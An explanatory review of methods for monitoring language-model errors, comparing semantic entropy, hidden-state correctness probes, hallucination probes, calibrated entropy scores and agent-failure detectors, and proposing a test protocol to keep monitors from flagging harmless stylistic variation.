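| Task | Semantic entropy | Graded score | TopK | CoCoA | Gated | Stacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law questions | 0.507 | 0.538 | 0.721 | 0.586 | 0.611 | 0.714 |
| AmbigQA | 0.623 | 0.629 | 0.630 | 0.670 | 0.649 | 0.629 |
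| HotpotQA | 0.624 | 0.668 | 0.709 | 0.702 | 0.691 | 0.720 |
| SQuAD | 0.481 | 0.549 | 0.745 | 0.621 | 0.655 | 0.678 |
| Financial summaries | 0.492 | 0.750 | 0.560 | 0.694 | 0.409 | 0.630 |
| Handwritten cheques | 0.500 | 0.774 | 0.812 | 0.770 | 0.809 | 0.808 |

GPT-5.4's interface returned only one candidate per token, so the entropy term in TopK was zero. The model's results in this table come entirely from the variation in confidence between samples. A monitor can evidently get useful information from token probabilities without measuring entropy.

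Results from the graded score suggest that some errors only look consistent. On financial summaries and cheques, semantic entropy was no better than guessing, while the graded score reached 0.750 and 0.774 from the same similarity measurements, so the samples must have differed in ways that clustering concealed. Pawar and colleagues note that one misread digit can change the amount on a cheque but barely affect the answer's overall meaning. Comparing the digits directly could reveal such errors without token scores.

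Token scores miss many of the remaining errors. Depending on the task, 21% to 56% of wrong answers with a single cluster had a lower TopK score than the median correct answer. If the score were unrelated to correctness, the figure would be about 50%.

### Adding a correctness probe

If a model repeats an error and is certain of every token, the error is hard to detect from its output probabilities. A correctness probe instead uses the model's hidden states, and is trained on labelled examples to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. On TruthfulQA, Cho and colleagues' probes had AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.94 across four models, compared with 0.55 to 0.60 for semantic entropy on the same models.

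Those probes had an easier task than a monitor would because they judged answers from the dataset, not the model's own. Their performance also depended on their training data. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA had average AUROCs of 0.39–0.66 on three other question sets. Training on several sets at once raised the range to 0.73–0.91 for the five tuned models.

*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on answers that models wrote themselves. The tests used four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA, BioASQ and the open-ended medical question set MedicalQA. The probe uses the hidden state at the end of the question to predict whether the model's answer will be correct. A second small classifier combines that prediction with an entropy score.

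Combining semantic entropy with the probe worked best for Qwen3 4B on TriviaQA. Many right and wrong answers had a semantic entropy of zero, but the probe gave them different scores. The AUROC was 0.844 for semantic entropy, 0.888 for the probe and 0.910 for both together.

This result was not typical. Adding the probe to semantic entropy raised the AUROC in only five of the 12 combinations of model and question set, and the average fell from 0.763 to 0.758. The AUROC rose on all three question sets for Qwen and on two for Gemma, but on none for Llama or Ministral. The probe helped more often when added to mean surprisal, a much weaker score, improving ten of the 12 results.

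For Ministral on MedicalQA, the combined score reached only 0.628, compared with 0.772 for semantic entropy alone and 0.569 for the probe alone, so the second classifier clearly gave the probe too much weight. Phillips and colleagues trained that classifier on the same questions as the probe, where the probe's predictions look better than they would on new questions. Training the classifier on separate questions might avoid this.

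A probe can also help in ways that the AUROC does not show. If a system should answer only when its error rate will be low, the strictest rule available with semantic entropy is to accept only answers that score zero. In Ma and colleagues' test of Qwen3-8B on Chinese SimpleQA, 44% of those answers were wrong. Semantic entropy cannot rank them any further because their scores are tied, but a probe can.

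For Ministral on BioASQ, with entropy scores alone, the error rate among accepted answers did not fall below 15% unless the system refused nearly all questions. Scores that included the probe achieved lower error rates, even though adding the probe to semantic entropy reduced the AUROC from 0.811 to 0.791.

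## How should a monitor be built and tested so that it does not flag style?

Flags help people only if they point to real mistakes. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* with 30 programmers at a large technology company. Each had up to ten minutes to fix each of three faulty Python programs written by Codex, an early OpenAI code model.

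One program had no highlights, another had highlights on tokens with a probability below 0.694, and the third had highlights on tokens that people were likely to edit. To find these likely edits, the researchers had nine other programmers fix the same programs, six per task, and chose the tokens that at least four of the six had changed. Both kinds of highlighting covered about the same amount of text, 205 and 203 characters over the three tasks.

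| Measure | No highlights | Improbable tokens | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per task | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Highlighted tokens that programmers changed | – | 26.1% | 64.7% |
| Other tokens that programmers changed | 20.7% | 19.1% | 12.9% |
| Rated usefulness of highlights (1 to 7) | – | 2.93 | 3.92 |

Highlighting improbable tokens gave no measurable benefit over having no highlights. Programmers finished faster with likely edits highlighted than with improbable tokens highlighted. They also added less code with likely edits highlighted than with no highlights. The differences in tests passed were not statistically significant.

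Many of the improbable tokens were harmless choices, such as words that open or close a block of code ("def", "if", "return"), comparison operators and new variable names. In one program, the main error was an extra "0" at the end of every output. The edit-based tool highlighted only that zero, while the probability-based tool highlighted correct words such as "class" and "else".

The edit-based highlights came from people who had fixed the same programs, so they were close to an answer key. The study therefore shows that well-placed flags help, but not that a monitor could place them as well in new code. The probability threshold of 0.694 was also generous. It corresponds to a surprisal of only 0.37 nats, so the tool highlighted many tokens that Codex was fairly sure of. A stricter threshold would have highlighted less text and might have been more accurate.

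### Training a probe on false names

To place flags well in new text, a monitor can learn from labelled errors. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag false names, dates and citations while a model is writing. The method works as follows:

1. Models write long answers about topics such as science, famous people and court cases.
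2. Claude 4 Sonnet searches the web and labels each entity as supported, unsupported or lacking enough information. Entities with either of the last two labels count as hallucinated.
3. A probe converts the hidden state $\mathbf{h}_i$ at each token into a probability of error, $p_i = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{h}_i + b)$, where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training sets the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$.
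4. The highest $p_i$ within an entity becomes the entity's score.

Training treats all text outside the entities as correct, so the probe learns to give sentence openings and connectives low scores. Because an error may affect only part of an entity, such as the "02" in "born in 2002", training shifts gradually from labelling every token to requiring at least one high score in a false entity and none in a true one.

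The table compares AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. The LoRA probe also trains small additions to the model's own weights:

| Test set | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long answers) | 0.712 | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| HealthBench (medical) | 0.647 | 0.604 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| TriviaQA | 0.842 | 0.810 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
| MATH | 0.689 | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

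The long-answer evaluation scored only entities, so uncertainty about how to open a sentence couldn't cause a false alarm for any method. Token entropy still had an AUROC of only 0.71. Filtering out every harmless opening and connective would therefore leave a token-entropy monitor mediocre at telling correct entities from incorrect ones.

The probes worked well on medical text and mathematics, neither of which was in their training data. Their advantage over entropy measures was less consistent for Llama 3.1 8B. Its linear probe did slightly worse than token entropy on TriviaQA (0.918 against 0.938) and slightly worse than semantic entropy on MATH (0.845 against 0.852). Probes trained only on short answers had AUROCs about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers.

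LoRA probes also detected errors in text by other models, usually with an AUROC within 0.02 to 0.04 of the score on their own model's text. Obeso and colleagues conclude that the probes mostly detect signs of factuality that models share. But the probes may partly learn which kinds of entity tend to be false, such as obscure citations. Such a probe could flag correct citations because they are obscure, so its false alarms need checking separately for each kind of entity.

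The labels are costly and imperfect. A human annotator agreed with 84% of the labels in a sample of 50. When the researchers planted errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, the labelling system found 81% of them but marked 16% of the unchanged entities as errors. Some of a probe's apparent false alarms and successes may therefore be due to mistakes in the labels.

The LoRA probe caught 72% of the hallucinated entities in LongFact answers, and token entropy caught 30%, when each was set to falsely flag 10% of correct entities. If one entity in ten were false, about 45% of the probe's flags would be right, compared with 25% of the flags from entropy. Obeso and colleagues don't consider this reliable enough for practical use. When they used probes to stop a model from giving doubtful answers, reducing hallucinations meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct answers.

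### Comparing an answer with normal text

A monitor can also use ordinary correct text to learn how much entropy is normal. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, propose the Calibrated Entropy Score (CES), which requires only one answer and its token probabilities:

1. Collect the model's answers to a set of questions and have a person or another model remove the wrong ones.
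2. Pool the token entropies of the remaining answers. Let $\hat F_0(z)$ be the share of these entropies that are no higher than $z$.
3. For a new answer, find the mean token entropy $\bar h$ and the maximum $h_{\max}$.
4. Look up both in the reference distribution and combine them:

$$\text{CES} = \sqrt{\hat F_0(\bar h)\;\hat F_0(h_{\max})}.$$

If the new answer's mean is higher than 70% of the reference entropies and its maximum is higher than 98%, the score is $\sqrt{0.70 \times 0.98} = 0.83$. Including the maximum keeps some evidence of a short error that the mean alone would dilute.

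Villani and colleagues tested ten models on eight question sets, with 500 answers for each combination. CES ranked close to the best of 17 methods, and its results were statistically indistinguishable from those of several methods that sample repeatedly. But it improved only slightly on mean entropy. Averaged over the eight question sets, the AUROC with Llama 3 8B was 0.665 for CES and 0.660 for mean entropy, and with GPT-4o-mini it was 0.678 and 0.674. The researchers built each reference distribution from the same answers they used to measure the AUROC, so performance on new answers could be slightly lower.

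The formula suggests that the gain should be small. Converting entropies to percentiles preserves their order, so calibrating the mean alone would leave its AUROC almost unchanged. Any real improvement must come from adding the maximum. The reference distribution helps by putting scores on a common scale, which should make it easier to use one threshold for several models.

CES also had nearly the same AUROCs when its reference included all 500 answers instead of only the correct ones, so a monitor may not need labels to build its reference. It would still need some labels to check how many errors a given threshold catches.

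The method comes with a proof that error rates fall exponentially as answers get longer. The proof assumes that the token entropies in a correct answer are independent draws from one distribution. Real entropies follow patterns. For example, Xu and colleagues found that entropy falls from the start of a sentence to its end in news summaries. The maximum also depends on answer length. If the proof's assumption held, the highest entropy in a correct ten-token answer would be at about the 91st percentile of the reference on average, and in a correct 100-token answer at about the 99th.

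The reference distribution fits only answers written in the same style as those used to build it. Suppose it was built from terse answers, and the company then asks the model to be more conversational. A correct answer's mean might move from the 60th percentile to the 80th and its maximum from the 97th to the 99th. Its score would rise from 0.76 to 0.89 even though its facts had not changed. A monitor with a threshold of 0.85 would then flag it.

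Villani and colleagues used short-answer questions and always had the model generate its most likely token. They leave long answers and random sampling to future work and warn that the test loses power below ten tokens. For varied text, using a separate reference for each kind of request might make the monitor flag style less often. Comparing sentence openings only with other sentence openings might help too, but both ideas need testing.

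### Tracking the accuracy of a deployed model

Entropy can be too noisy to judge one answer and still be useful for estimating accuracy over many. In the *Entropy Sentinel* monitor, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro summarise each answer's token probabilities with up to 17 numbers, such as the mean, maximum and sum of the entropies. A small classifier turns these into an estimate $\hat P(x)$ that answer $x$ is correct. For a group of answers $D$, such as all chemistry questions this week, the estimated accuracy is the average:

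$$\hat A(D) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \hat P(x).$$

The researchers trained the classifier on an easy and a very hard set of mathematics problems and tested it on eight other science and mathematics sets. For nine models, the average error in estimated accuracy ranged from 3 to 15 percentage points. The estimates could be close even when the classifier was barely better than guessing on single answers, because averaging cancels much of the random error. A company could therefore use such a monitor to decide which topics need attention, but not which answers to block.

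Training data had a large effect. When the classifier was trained on one problem set, its typical error was 20 to 27 points, depending on the model. With four sets, it was 6 to 16 points. The best training sets included both problems the model usually solved and problems it usually failed.

Open-ended chat was harder to monitor. The researchers trained the monitor on a judge model's marks for ten categories of conversation and used it to predict the marks for the eleventh. For four of the nine models, the predictions correlated strongly with the judge's marks, at 0.79 to 0.91, but the correlations for the other five were not statistically significant. Because judges may prefer longer answers, the researchers also checked whether the monitor was merely measuring length. For Phi-3.5-Mini, length alone correlated with the marks at 0.13, compared with 0.91 for the entropy features. For Llama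 3.1 8B, the correlations were 0.75 and 0.89.

Averaging over more answers doesn't cancel an error that they all share. If a new system prompt makes every answer more conversational, the monitor may report lower accuracy for every topic. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro recommend retraining the monitor whenever the prompt, answer format or sampling settings change. Testing the model on a small set of questions with known answers before and after each change would show whether its accuracy had really shifted.

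### Agents and their tools

An AI agent uses a model to carry out a task over many steps, often by calling tools such as a search engine or a customer database. Its failures don't always raise token entropy. An agent can confidently repeat a useless search or accurately copy wrong data from a tool.

*TRACER* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) combines token probabilities with signs that an agent is failing. For each step, it averages the surprisal of content tokens only, leaving out words on a list of common words, pure numbers, and tokens whose probability is above a fixed cut-off. It also checks whether the agent is repeating itself, whether a tool's output matches the request, and whether the user's reply fits the agent's message. The highest of these weighted signals becomes the step's risk, and the riskiest steps determine the score for the whole task.

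TRACER predicted failed tasks better than the other methods in all nine combinations of three models and three simulated customer-service settings (an airline, a shop and a telephone company). Its AUROCs ranged from 0.673 to 0.809, compared with 0.533 to 0.686 for semantic entropy and 0.468 to 0.649 for normalised token entropy. These comparisons test the combined score, so they don't show how much the content filter contributed.

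The filter could make some style alarms worse. Suppose a step contains 20 tokens, and the only content word below the cut-off is a harmless synonym with a surprisal of 2.3 nats. The filter removes the other 19 tokens, so the step scores 2.3. If those 19 averaged 0.1, the mean over all 20 tokens would be 0.21. The filter also ignores pure numbers, which could hide uncertainty about a price or a date.

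Tayebati and colleagues support their measure theoretically by showing that expected surprisal on content tokens splits into aleatoric and epistemic parts, much as Tomov and colleagues split it for whole answers. The split holds only for tokens drawn from the true distribution. An agent samples tokens from its own distribution, so the result doesn't show that the measure detects ignorance.

TRACER also gives early warnings. In the shop tasks, it flagged 97% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's failures within the first fifth of the conversation, compared with 66% for semantic entropy. The 97% covers only failed tasks, so it doesn't measure false alarms. TRACER's final scores had an AUROC of 0.673 for the same model and tasks. If the early scores rank tasks no better than the final ones, a threshold that catches 97% of failures must also flag at least 31% of successful tasks.

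*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a survey by Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), explains why methods for single answers don't transfer easily to agents. Grouping samples by meaning is harder for actions than for sentences, because two actions are equivalent only if they have the same consequences for the task. Searching for a customer by email or by order number may lead to the same record, while two nearly identical commands may delete different files.

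Accurate confidence at each step also doesn't guarantee accurate confidence in the whole task. In an example from Lin and colleagues, an agent must complete two steps, each of which succeeds half the time. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a 25% chance of finishing. But if the same coin toss decides both steps, the real chance is 50% when both need heads and zero when one needs heads and the other needs tails.

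One recommendation is to check an agent's confidence at several points during a task and report the results for each point separately. Suppose an agent estimates a 60% chance of success both early and late. If 80% of tasks that reach the early point succeed, but only 40% of those that reach the late point do, pooling equal numbers of both makes the estimates look perfectly calibrated because the errors cancel. In experiments on four models, with tasks of up to 50 steps, pooling hid overconfidence that appeared only late. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than the step number alone.

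The software that supplies the model's tools, runs them and returns their results, often called a harness, also matters. *AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran the same models in three harnesses and found that token entropy often fell after a tool returned a result, whether the final answer was right or wrong. Some long, wrong solutions had low entropy on average. A tool result probably makes the next words easier to predict even when the agent has asked the wrong question.

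The harness also changed which tasks a model failed and how. Qwen3.5-27B did worse with every harness than without one on all five sets of questions with fixed answers, while the ZeroClaw harness improved Gemma-4-31B on all five. On one set of expert-level questions, 13.0% of the wrong attempts with the OpenCode harness ran out of budget, compared with none for ZeroClaw. Since the harness changes both the text and the errors, a link between entropy and error found with one harness may not hold with another. A monitor therefore needs a new test whenever the harness changes, even if the model stays the same.

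### A test protocol

The checks below test whether a monitor responds to style, which a high AUROC on one set of answers doesn't show. The last column separates published practice from proposals that follow from the evidence but still need testing.

| Check | Desired result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Restyle correct answers | Scores and flags barely change | Proposal |
| Change one fact | The score rises | Obeso and colleagues planted errors to test labels; using them to test a monitor's response to style is a proposal |
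| Compare answers of similar length | Errors still score higher | Memoli Buffa and Del Corro tested length alone; the length bands are a proposal |
| Count false alarms by token type | No harmless type dominates | Yeh and colleagues did this for several scores |
| Fix the threshold on separate data | The false-alarm rate holds on new answers | Standard practice; repeating it for each style is a proposal |

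To test whether a monitor flags style, the tester should have the monitored model answer the same questions briefly, in full sentences, conversationally and as a list, then compare the monitor's scores on the correct answers only. Paraphrases by another model are less suitable, because the monitored model may assign low probability to their unfamiliar wording for reasons that wouldn't arise in use. A method that samples several answers should also be tested on a mixture of short and padded ones, because it may put answers with the same meaning in different clusters.

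The result is easiest to understand as a change in the false-alarm rate. If a monitor flags 10 of 200 correct answers in the usual style and 30 of 200 in a conversational style, the rate has risen from 5% to 15%. Testers must also check the restyled answers for new claims, since a conversational answer may add a false one.

Replacing "1932" with "1923" in a correct answer tests whether a monitor responds to content, but the result depends on the kind of score the monitor uses. Token entropy at the start of the date cannot change, because it depends only on the preceding text. Surprisal will usually rise, partly because the tester inserted something the model was unlikely to write. An entropy monitor can therefore fail this test even if it detects real errors, and a surprisal monitor can pass it too easily.

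The test needs natural errors as well. The tester can sample several answers to each question and pair a correct one with a wrong one of similar style. Ordinary semantic entropy gives both answers the same score because it measures the spread of all the samples, so testing it requires comparing different questions with matched style and length.

**Length.** Lin and colleagues warn that a score which rises with length can seem to predict errors merely because longer answers are wrong more often. Dividing by the number of tokens reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose a test set contains these answers:

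| Length | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 90 | 10 |
| Long | 50 | 50 |

A monitor that scores every long answer 1 and every short answer 0 has an AUROC of 0.74 on this set, counting ties as half, but it is no better than guessing within each length band. A test report should therefore give the AUROC of length alone and the monitor's AUROC within narrow length bands. Length may still be a useful signal on difficult mathematics problems, but an instruction to write more briefly could make it useless.

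The tester should report false alarms and the share of errors caught separately for each type of token: sentence openings, connectives, formatting, names, numbers and negations. Both figures are necessary because a monitor can avoid all false alarms on numbers by ignoring numbers. The tester should also check whether a few long texts dominate the counts. In one group of 75 agent runs that Zhou and colleagues examined, tool use made up 61.0% of all steps, but every tool step came from a single run. The average share per run was 1.3%.

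The tester should choose the threshold on one set of questions and measure false alarms on another, keeping all versions of a question in the same set. For a target false-alarm rate of 5%, the tester can score 200 correct answers and use the 191st lowest score as the threshold. A new correct answer from the same source then has at most a 5% chance of scoring above it.

That guarantee no longer holds when the style changes, so the tester should keep the threshold fixed while trying the other styles. The test set must also be large enough to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely. Five false alarms among 100 correct answers give a measured rate of 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%.
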